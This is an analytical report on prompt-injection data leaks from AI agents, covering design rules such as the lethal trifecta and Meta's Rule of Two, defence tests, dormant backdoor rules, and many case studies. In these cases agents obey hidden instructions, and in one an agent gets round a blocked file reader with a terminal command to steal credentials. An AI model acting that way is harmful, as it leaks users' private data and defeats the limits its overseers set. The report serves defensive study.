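Anthropic and METR had to infer from tests whether a model lacks an ability that a disaster requires. The designer of an AI agent can remove some conditions directly by choosing what the agent reads and which tools it gets. A browser agent without the user's passwords can't log in to the user's bank, however capable the model is. But useful agents tend to need the same access that an attacker needs.

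### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's lethal trifecta consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of external communication that could carry stolen data. Untrusted content is any text or image given to the model that could have come from an attacker.

A company can check its own product for this combination, but many users now assemble agents themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages them to mix tools from different suppliers, and no supplier can protect them against the combination. A single tool can also create it. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The connector could read public comments from strangers, open private code, and publish proposed changes that a stranger could see.

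Meta turned the idea into a rule for developers. For now, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

A session is a period of work during which the same text stays in the model's context. Changing state includes deleting a file or paying a deposit, which can do harm without leaking anything. Meta describes a hypothetical agent for each permitted pair.

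| Pair | Meta's example | How the designer restricts the third property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's personal details | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the assistant opens only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it constructed itself |
| A and C | A research assistant that fills in forms and sends requests to any website | The browser runs in isolation without the user's logins, and the assistant gets little private information beyond the request |
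| B and C | A coding agent that can change a company's live systems | Filters admit only data from trusted authors, and people review material that the filters wrongly reject |

An agent may switch pairs of conditions during a session if it can't switch back. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access and loses the ability to communicate. Any hidden instruction it picked up on the web is still in its context, so restoring communication would give the attacker every condition the attack needs.

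If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta advises against letting the agent work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the designer must provide another reliable check.

### Whether two properties are safe

Meta's original diagram labelled the pairs "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, objected that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B may write and communicate freely, but not with "any systems that matter" to its user's security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, Ayzenberg called the rule "a minimum bar" for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection and said it does not describe a sufficient level of security.

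This reply answers the objection by making B very broad, so the designer has to decide which systems matter. It also leaves out harm to other people. For example, a hidden instruction could make Meta's research assistant post spam on a stranger's website without harming the user. Meta lists spam among the threats the rule does not cover.

Counting properties separately for each session can also miss attacks that span sessions. Suppose an assistant reads a hostile web page and saves a note to its long-term memory. The next day it reads the note in a session with private data and email but no web access. That session seems to have only B and C, but a stranger effectively wrote the note. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a two-stage attack of this kind, in which one message plants a dormant rule and a later, ordinary-looking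 message activates it.

A designer can close the gap by treating everything an agent writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted too. But the "untrusted" label spreads quickly. One participant in the Hacker News discussion noted that it would cover any customer database that has ever stored an email, and that database is often a business's most trusted source.

### Small leak rates and many attempts

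A designer who needs all three properties can still try to make the model less likely to obey a hidden instruction. This helps less than it seems to if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of leaking data and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If a defense stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is over 99%. If the designer has removed a necessary condition entirely, that chance stays at zero. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, therefore calls 99% protection a failing grade in application security.

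Real attempts are rarely independent. For example, 1% of wordings might always work and the rest never. Resending a failed email would then never work, but an attacker who found a working one could use it against many people. The defender may also notice the attack and stop it before the hundredth attempt. So the 63% figure illustrates how repeated attempts increase the risk, but it is not a prediction for a particular product.

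OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, comes close to removing the exit by limiting outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison approves of the mode because it enforces these limits with fixed rules rather than another AI model, which an attacker might fool. Willison also thinks the exit is generally the easiest of the three properties to give up. But the mode makes ChatGPT less useful, and OpenAI intends it for people at higher risk. Willison infers that the default settings don't robustly protect everyone else from a determined attacker.

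### Separating instructions from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a design that allows an agent to keep all three properties. CaMeL targets the ability of a stranger's text to direct what the agent does, the condition missing from Willison's and Meta's lists.

Suppose a user asks Email-Bot to send Bob the document he requested in his last email. Under CaMeL, one language model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program: find Bob's last email, extract the name of the document, find the file and send it to Bob. A second model reads the email, but it has no tools and can only return the document's name. Ordinary software carries out the program.

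If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the instruction may mislead the second model, but the model can't add a step to the program. The worst it can do is return the wrong name, which might make the bot send Bob a confidential file. To prevent this, the software labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and checks those labels against security rules before using a tool. If the rules don't allow Bob to see the file, the software refuses to send it or asks the user.

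Hidden text can't choose the agent's actions or send data where the rules forbid, however the attacker words it, as long as the rules are right and the software enforces them correctly. The extracted information can still be false, so a doctored invoice could mislead the user.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. The first version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. The average loss is modest, but it is much larger for some kinds of task. A request like "Do whatever Bob's email asks" is difficult because the program has to be written before the agent reads the email.

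Brodt and colleagues reviewed defences against such attacks and judged that this kind of separation takes a lot of work to build and makes a system much harder to use. They concluded that every measure that truly prevents an attack significantly affects usability. When CaMeL asks the user for permission, its protection also depends on the user paying attention.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

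Many simpler defences try to persuade or train the model to ignore hidden instructions, or filter its inputs. Their developers have often tested them on a fixed collection of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although developers had originally reported success rates near zero for the majority. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who found a successful attack in every scenario.

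Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much computing that would take. Ordinary criminals would probably do worse. They may also get less practice, as another participant in the discussion on frontpage pointed out. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page often can't see the agents that will read it, whereas an AI that takes drive-through orders does the same job all day, so an attacker has many chances to learn. Even so, the results are a good reason to distrust a low success rate measured only against old attacks.

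Newer models can resist many attempts. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email a test assistant and extract a secret. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a short list of rules against obeying emails. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a leak rate above about 0.05% would be unlikely. Many participants probably tried similar tricks, though, so the evidence is weaker than 6,000 independent attempts would provide.

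*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of defence on the same agent. A user asked the agent to summarise a web page where an attacker had hidden an instruction to send a secret to an outside address. The agent sent data to the attacker in 88% of 480 runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, its answer to the user looked harmless, so checking only the answer would have missed the leak.

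They then tried several controls, with 30 runs each, on a version of the attack that always worked against an undefended agent.

| Control | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| An instruction never to obey web content | 67% |
| Both the labels and the instruction | 57% |
| A list of approved domains for outgoing requests | 0% |
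| A block on suspicious-looking addresses | 0% |
| A filter for words associated with secrets | 0% |
| A filter for random-looking text | 0% |

With the list of approved domains, the agent still tried to send the secret in all 30 runs. The attempts failed because software outside the model checked each address, so it no longer mattered whether the model obeyed.

The evidence for the filters is less convincing. The agent made no attempts when the filter for random-looking text was active. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model was avoiding such text, but don't explain how it could have known about the filter. They also found that an attacker could make individual requests look less suspicious by splitting the secret into four parts, though this made the attack fail more often.

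The approved list's success also needs qualifying, because the attacker's address was deliberately one that no reasonable list would include. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers could send data through a compromised legitimate site or a redirect on a trusted one, and researchers have found ways to send data out through approved domains in several commercial products. The agent also used a small open model with the secret directly in its context, so the 88% figure is a poor guide to how often the best current models would leak.

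### Human approval and auto mode

Meta relies on human approval when an agent needs all three properties, but people often review requests poorly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them, and they approved 97% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier trained to tell safe actions from dangerous ones decides instead.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew the study was evaluating them but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through the session, each was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode would have blocked 937 (89%) of the commands.

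Using both checks would have helped very little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than real users. But Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People do examine some decisions more closely. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. So asking for approval rarely, and about something substantial, may work better than asking about every command.

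### What zero in 720 can show

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and tried each 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode.

Zero successes in 720 attempts are consistent with a small but real risk. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of roughly 0.42% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time, so the test rules out only higher rates by the usual 95% standard. At a rate of 0.42%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once.

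Repeated runs of the same scenario aren't fully independent evidence, because an attack that fails once will probably fail again. If the attack in each scenario always succeeds or always fails, the effective sample size is 72, and the upper limit rises to about 4%. The test can't show whether the true rate is far below either limit.

It also can't show how much auto mode contributed. With permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would produce no successes about half the time, so the models themselves may account for most of the result. There is some evidence that auto mode helps with browsing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, the earlier result of zero successes in 129 browser scenarios held only with auto mode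 on.

These limits also assume that future attacks resemble those in the test. The test attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so they did not adapt to auto mode. The experiments by Nasr and colleagues show how much adaptation can matter. In a separate pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, searched for attacks that the classifier missed, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not the expected miss rate in normal use.

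Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Willison later agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model didn't follow instructions from the attacker's website. This is an example of substitution, because a defence that stopped every prompt injection could still leave the user open to such an attack.

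Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in isolation, with restricted network access and without important passwords, and Willison agrees. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

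### The promptware kill chain

A longer list of steps may seem to give a defender more places to stop an attack. In the promptware kill chain that Brodt and colleagues propose, an attacker gets a malicious prompt into the system, overcomes the model's restrictions, explores what the agent can reach, survives into later sessions, sets up remote control, spreads to other systems, and finally does the harm. Brodt and colleagues applied these stages to 36 attacks and demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026. None used all seven, and the most that any used was five. Counting from their list gives these totals:

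| Stage | Cases that used it, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 36 |
| Jailbreaking or otherwise overriding restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 1 |
| Persistence | 17 |
| Command and control | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 11 |
| Harmful action | 36 |

Only the entry and the final action appear in all 36 cases, more or less by definition, because Brodt and colleagues count only attacks that begin with a prompt, and the last stage covers whatever harm results. Perfect protection against remote control would have affected two cases. Perfect protection against persistence would have affected 17. These include both remote-control cases, because this kind of remote control requires persistence. Some of the 17 attackers might still have done damage within a single session.

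Brodt and colleagues warn that attackers may skip stages, and these counts support that warning. The researchers offer the chain only as an aid to structured thinking, and it is useful for that, since an agent that can't spread an attack to other systems will probably do less damage.

### Five elements of a leak

Matsuoka's paper, nicknamed "Order 66" after a command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against the people it was protecting, makes a stronger claim. It is about hidden malicious rules that lie dormant in an AI system until something activates them. For such a rule to leak data, Matsuoka writes, five things must all be true:

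S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

The symbol ∧ means "and". S is access to a secret, T is the activation of the trigger, A is authority to propose or carry out an action, E is an allowed exit, and R is an adversary who can receive or decode the result. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak.

The logic is sound, and each element seems necessary for a leak of this kind. But removing an element is harder than the formula suggests, because a single letter can stand for many possibilities. E is false only if every exit is closed, so closing one of Email-Bot's three exits would not be enough. T can be a phrase, a date or an unusual combination of topics, and no tester can try them all. R depends mostly on the attacker. By contrast, disconnecting a locally run model from all networks makes E false for any leak the model attempts on its own, even if someone has trained it to send data out.

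Matsuoka gives a fuller model of an attack that damages many agents' systems at once. It has six core conditions, and removing any one of them blocks the attack. A malicious rule must be present, survive until needed, and receive its trigger. The affected agents must have authority to act, important targets must be within reach, and containment and recovery must fail.

The rule and its trigger must also reach enough agents, which can happen in three ways. An attacker can plant the rule in a widely used model or add-on before release, or in agents' memories afterwards, and then broadcast the trigger. Or the agents can infect one another. Scanning models before release therefore leaves two routes open. A defender who can't remove a core condition must block all three routes, which means stopping infection between agents and either blocking the broadcasts or preventing the rule from being planted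 both before and after release.

Matsuoka found no public record of an attack that went through the whole sequence, although researchers have demonstrated the individual parts. The model is therefore more useful for comparing defences than for estimating how likely such an attack is.

Matsuoka points out that some of the six core conditions are harder to remove than others. Finding every hidden rule or recognising every trigger requires judging what text means or where it came from, and those judgements may be incomplete. Software outside the model can enforce limits on authority and access to targets, and backups that the agents can't reach make recovery possible. A list of permissions that the model itself interprets does not give the same assurance. If Email-Bot is instructed to write only to trusted recipients, a hidden instruction may override that rule, but a mail server can still block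 messages to any other address.

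## How data escaped after AI products closed an exit

During 2025 and 2026, security researchers repeatedly got private data out of commercial AI agents whose makers had restricted some ways out but left others open. In most cases, the data went out in the address of a web page or image, which the receiving server could record.

### Addresses that the product trusted

Salesforce sells software for keeping records of customers and sales leads, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build AI agents that use those records. In July 2025, the security firm Noma reported that a stranger could write instructions for the agent into a public form for potential customers. The instructions took effect only when an employee asked the agent about the new lead. The agent then looked up other leads' email addresses and added them to an image's URL.

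Salesforce already had a rule against loading images from untrusted sites, and the software enforced it correctly. But the list of trusted sites still included a domain whose registration had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Noma's researchers registered the domain and received the data.

Salesforce took back the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to any web address outside a trusted list. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a later leak that started from the same kind of public form. The agent sent the lead data by email, which even a perfect list of web addresses would not have stopped. Salesforce had called the list a "defense-in-depth control", meaning one layer among several, so it hadn't promised the list would be enough. It patched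 the email leak too.

A trusted domain can also host services that the product's designer didn't consider. Superhuman AI, an email assistant, could load images from the Google domain that hosts both Google Docs and Google Forms, and Forms can save data included in a request. In a January 2026 demonstration that Willison describes, a malicious email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form. Superhuman quickly fixed the flaw. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses the same Google domain as its example of an address to trust. Agentforce Coworker may well handle requests differently and not have this flaw, but an administrator could understandably approve the domain.

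The code editor Google Antigravity came with a default list of sites its browser could visit, including a public logging service where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a user asks the agent to follow an online guide that contains instructions hidden in tiny type. The agent collects some of the user's code and the credentials for an Amazon cloud account, then sends both to the logging service.

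Antigravity's default settings should also have kept the agent from reading the file that held the credentials. When they blocked its normal file reader, the agent printed the file with a terminal command. So the attack bypassed a restriction on private data as well as one on outgoing requests. It worked only if the user had set up the browser tools, but PromptArmor found three other leaks that didn't require them.

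Google warned new Antigravity users about data leaks and listed leaks through the browser agent as a known issue that it was working to fix, so PromptArmor published its findings without reporting them privately first. According to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger had reported some of Antigravity's flaws in May 2025 to the makers of Windsurf, the editor Google based Antigravity on. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) describes another leak that exploits Antigravity's ability to read local secrets, open web pages and display images in the chat.

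Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, ran code in a virtual machine that blocked almost all outside addresses but could still reach Anthropic's own file-upload service. Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, PromptArmor gave it a document containing hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how the agent then uploaded a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers to that account. The network restriction checked that the file was going to Anthropic, but not whose account would receive it.

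Rehberger described this exit in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* before Cowork existed. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged the problem then but didn't fix it. After the Cowork demonstration, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine.

Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* attack used the same exit and could take a user's past conversations from the ordinary Claude chat service. Anthropic had fixed the way the hidden instructions got in but was still working on the remaining issues when Oasis published. An attacker who found another way to deliver instructions could have used the same exit until Anthropic closed it.

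### Requests that escaped the approval step

Notion, a service for shared documents and databases, released AI agents in September 2025. Within a day, a researcher at the security firm CodeIntegrity showed how to make one leak a list of clients and the revenue from each. Hidden instructions in a PDF led the agent to put the list into a web address and pass that address to its search tool, which accepted addresses as well as search terms. Notion's ordinary access controls didn't prevent this because the agent was working for a user who was allowed to see the list.

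Notion now names abuse of web search as a risk. Its defences include better detection of hidden commands, and administrators can turn off web search or restrict the addresses that agents visit. But data could also leave through image requests. In an attack that PromptArmor published in January 2026, a résumé included instructions for the agent to edit a table of job applicants and add an image whose address contained the table's text. Notion asked the user whether to trust the address. According to hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026), a summary of the research, the browser had already requested the image by then, so the data leaked even if the user refused. PromptArmor described the flaw as unpatched.

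Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent with access to a user's work files and messages, needed the user's approval to send an email or post in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. But messages to the user's own account went out immediately, without approval. Such a message could contain an image from an outside server, and opening the message made the mail or chat program request that image.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack in which image addresses carried links that let anyone download the user's files without logging in. The attack worked in all five trials. It also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, which is more advanced than the model the default setting sometimes used. Opus 4.7 leaked more documents because it searched for them more thoroughly.

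This case also shows that restricting Email-Bot to trusted recipients may not prevent a leak. A mail server that allows messages only to the user would have delivered this one, and the user's mail program would then have leaked the data. To close the exit, the designer would also have to control what happens when the recipient opens the message, for example by removing externally hosted images.

PromptArmor described the self-addressed messages as a risk of the product's design and did not include a response from Microsoft. It suggested that administrators block file downloads, but users could then view the affected files only in a browser, not in Microsoft's Office apps. PromptArmor also found that data could leave through a service that copied files in and out of the agent's isolated environment. It reported this flaw to Microsoft on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that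 it had mitigated it, according to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*.

### Leaking a name by choosing links

Anthropic had designed the web fetch tool in its Claude chat service to guard against data leaks. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked on pages it had already fetched, so it could not make up an address and add private text to it.

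The last of these permissions was enough for a leak. As Willison (2026) explains, the researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out information about the user by following the links in order. The sequence of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the site.

Paul had written every address in advance, so none contained private data. The information was in which links Claude chose. Choosing one of 26 links reveals one letter, so a ten-letter name takes ten requests. Two links are enough to reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question.

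Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no reward. It then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages, which closed this route. An attacker who controlled several search results could in principle still learn a little from which one Claude opened, but this would be much slower and harder to arrange.

An agent therefore "can communicate externally" whenever private data can affect anything an outsider can observe, including a search, an image request or the choice of a link. To remove this condition, a designer has to prevent every such effect.

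### Why companies still restrict the exit

Companies usually have more to lose by removing the other two conditions. The Salesforce form exists to collect text from strangers, and an agent that can't read the company's sales records can't do much with a new lead. Schneier says in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* that combining private data, outside content and external communication is "basically the point of AI agents". An agent with restricted communication can often still read and summarise, which may be most of what its user wants.

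But exits are also useful. Antigravity's browser lets the agent open and check the application it is building. Agentforce Coworker hides web addresses by default, and customers have to add outside sources to the trusted list before they can finish importing data from them. Each exception restores some usefulness but may also open another way for data to leave.

Sometimes a designer can easily limit the private data instead. For coding agents, Willison recommends using credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker could still steal these credentials, but they would be worth much less. After Anthropic published favourable results for auto mode in August 2026, he said he was more interested in keeping harmful tools and data away from agents than in relying on that kind of check.

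O'Reilly published an argument for using ordinary software to check every proposed action against fixed rules, whether or not the model has been fooled. Its example is a payment agent that can't approve more than $50,000, however persuasive a hidden instruction is. This works well for payments because the rule directly limits the harm, but rules about where data can be sent are harder to get right. In the Agentforce case, the software correctly checked whether a domain was on the trusted list, but the company needed to know who controlled the domain.

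### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations. It tries to close all the exits through which a prompt injection could take data out of ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode turns off some features entirely where OpenAI can't give strong guarantees that data is safe.

For example, it limits ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An attacker can still put instructions on a page, but the attacker's server can no longer record which pages ChatGPT opens. This should also prevent the letter-by-letter trick, because the choice of link stays inside OpenAI's network.

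OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page lists these restrictions and exceptions:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies only, which may be out of date |
| Images in ordinary answers and from the web | Restricted |
| Deep research, which writes reports from many sources, and agent mode, which carries out tasks | Off |
| Network access for code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users can't approve it |
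| Downloading files for data analysis | Off |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | Live access and changes blocked when they conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps in workspaces managed by an organisation | Administrators decide |
| Memory, uploaded files and sharing a conversation | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Unchanged |

The biggest remaining gap may be the apps that administrators allow. OpenAI advises them not to let ChatGPT make changes through an app unless they can confirm that a malicious outsider won't see the effects. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because an administrator could easily have decided that a message to the user's own inbox was private, as Microsoft apparently did with Copilot Cowork.

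OpenAI says a risk of data leaks may remain through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel in the Code Execution* describes a leak from the environment where ChatGPT runs code, even though OpenAI had restricted direct outside access from it. The leak happened in a regular conversation, so it isn't evidence of a flaw in Lockdown Mode, but it used an exit that the designers hadn't closed.

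So far, nobody appears to have publicly reported a bypass of Lockdown Mode. This is only weak evidence that it works, because researchers may have spent little time attacking it. Personal accounts have had it only since June 2026, and OpenAI originally designed it for a small group of security-conscious users. Users can also switch it off for a single chat.

### Demonstrations and actual thefts

One successful demonstration proves that a product had an open exit, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Researchers publish the leaks they find, and nobody counts the products they tried and failed to break. PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork succeeded in all five trials, which measures how reliable that finished attack was, not how likely a new attacker would be to find a working attack.

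Many of the researchers work for companies that sell security products. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform. That gives Noma a reason to emphasise the danger, but Salesforce's fixes are good evidence that the flaw was real.

Researchers produced all of these leaks as demonstrations, and none is a known theft. Despite its headline, SecurityWeek says only that attackers "could have" used the Agentforce flaw. Salesforce declined to say whether anyone had abused it, according to a Register article copied on updategamers (2025).

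Anyone who uses incident databases to count data thefts could mistake a researcher's test for a theft. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry partly written by AI, classifies the later Agentforce flaw and a similar one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio as direct harm, on the grounds that someone exploited them in practice. But the entry credits the discovery to researchers at Capsule Security.

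Confirmed losses are much harder to establish. In September 2025, Willison told The Economist that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". O'Reilly's article says attacks began to hit production systems later that year, but its main example is Noma's demonstration. It also says that most companies using such agents have so far avoided harm, and warns that each day without an incident makes the next risky connection feel safer.

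The small number of reported attacks could mean that few criminals have tried, that most attempts fail, or that victims haven't noticed. Noma's attack would have looked like ordinary traffic to a trusted domain, and Copilot Cowork never displayed the contents of the message that leaked the files. In June, OpenAI wrote on its help page that prompt injection was "not currently a major risk", a statement that security consultants found baffling, according to an article reposted on longform.social. OpenAI now calls it "a known security risk" on that page, but doesn't estimate how often it causes losses.

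## How attackers switch methods, and how often they do

The researchers who found new exits from AI products had a professional reason to keep looking after a company closed one. A criminal might look for another exit, choose another victim or give up. Most of the evidence on how often criminals do each comes from older fields, where governments and companies have blocked hijackings, burglaries, malicious email attachments and forged bank cards.

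### A model of the attacker's choice

Economists often model an attacker as choosing the path with the highest value, or doing nothing if no path is worth the trouble. A path's value is its chance of success multiplied by the gain, minus the money, effort and risk of prison involved. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Walter Enders, an economist who studies terrorism, compares terrorist groups to firms. Both have scarce resources, so if one type of attack becomes more expensive, a rational group switches to similar types.

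Suppose the best path is worth 10 to the attacker and the second best is worth 8. If the harm to victims matches these values, blocking the best path reduces the harm by only 2, because the attacker switches to the second. If no other path is worth trying, blocking the best one prevents all 10.

The gap between the two paths also limits how much a defender gains by raising the cost of the attacker's best path. Adding 2 makes it cost the same as the second path, and adding 5 gains the defender nothing more because the attacker switches to the second path instead.

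Switching can itself reduce what an attacker gains. If the attacker must first spend 5 learning the second method, that method is worth only 3 for a single attack, and the block saves 7. But a gang planning 100 attacks spends that 5 only once, or 0.05 per attack, so the block saves only 2.05 each time. The same block can therefore reduce an amateur's gain per attack far more than a professional's, even if both know the same alternatives.

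In practice, the second choice may do more or less harm than the first. If a block stops 100 attacks and 30 of them return in another form, each doing half the harm, the net gain is equivalent to 85 of the original attacks:

100 − (30 × 0.5) = 85

Suppose a defence blocks 100 equally harmful attacks. If all 100 return by another method but each does half the harm, the defence still prevents harm equal to 50 of the original attacks. If only 30 return but each does four times the harm, total harm rises by the equivalent of 20 original attacks. Judging a defence therefore requires knowing how much harm the returning attacks do, as well as how many return.

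### Defending against chance and against choice

A saboteur might switch targets if one port is better protected, but a storm won't. Suppose either could do damage of 10 at one port and 8 at another. The government has six units of money, and each unit spent at a port reduces the damage there by 1. If four in five storms hit the first port, the government should spend everything there, which reduces the damage at that port to 4. The expected damage from a storm is (0.8 × 4) + (0.2 × 8) = 4.8.

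A saboteur who can see these defences would attack the second port and do damage of 8. If the government instead spends four units on the first port and two on the second, an attack on either port does damage of 6, so the saboteur gains nothing by choosing between them. But expected storm damage rises from 4.8 to 6 under this plan.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved the general version of this problem, assuming that each unit of money reduces damage by a constant amount. The best policy is to concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect if the threat is random, but to spread it to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites if the attacker is strategic. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally among sites.

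American agencies have often ranked terrorist targets with a formula that leaves out the attacker's choice:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticises methods based on this formula, including one that the Department of Homeland Security used. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. Among other problems, the formula ignores correlations between these terms, which can reverse the ranking of risks.

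For example, suppose one warehouse has no guard on half of nights. A thief watches it and breaks in on exactly those nights, and always succeeds. Multiplying a 50% threat by a 50% vulnerability gives a 25% chance of theft per night, but the true chance is 50%. At a second warehouse, thieves come on 60% of nights without checking anything, and the lock fails 60% of the time, so the chance of theft is 36%. If the goods are equally valuable, the formula ranks the second warehouse as the greater risk, although the first loses more. Using the probability of success given that the thief comes would correct the calculation, but that probability would change if the owner hired another guard.

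Cox's alternative, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, is a two-level model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that methods developed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists can research their options before deciding what to do.

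This criticism is convincing, but the alternative is hard to use. To predict the attacker's best response, a defender needs to know which paths the attacker knows about and how much they value each. An attacker who doesn't know about the second port, or doesn't care about it, won't switch to it. Even someone who accepts the model can therefore use measurements of what attackers have done after a block.

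### Metal detectors and other terrorist attacks

Hijackings fell sharply after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, as William Landes reported in a 1978 study. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler later studied whether other attacks had increased.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to test whether the number of each type of attack shifted when each of six policies began. Their statistical model predicts the number of each type from the recent numbers of all types. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions (in which attackers hold hostages in a building) increased.

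Some types of attack therefore replaced hijacking, while another fell along with it. Counting only hijackings would have overestimated the benefit of metal detectors by missing the kidnappings, and underestimated it by missing the fall in diplomatic incidents. Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on how much harm each type of attack did. Sandler has described a similar trade-off when attackers bypassed protected facilities and targeted people instead. According to the NSF, the American science agency that funded some of this research, there may have been fewer recorded incidents, but the harm to people was greater.

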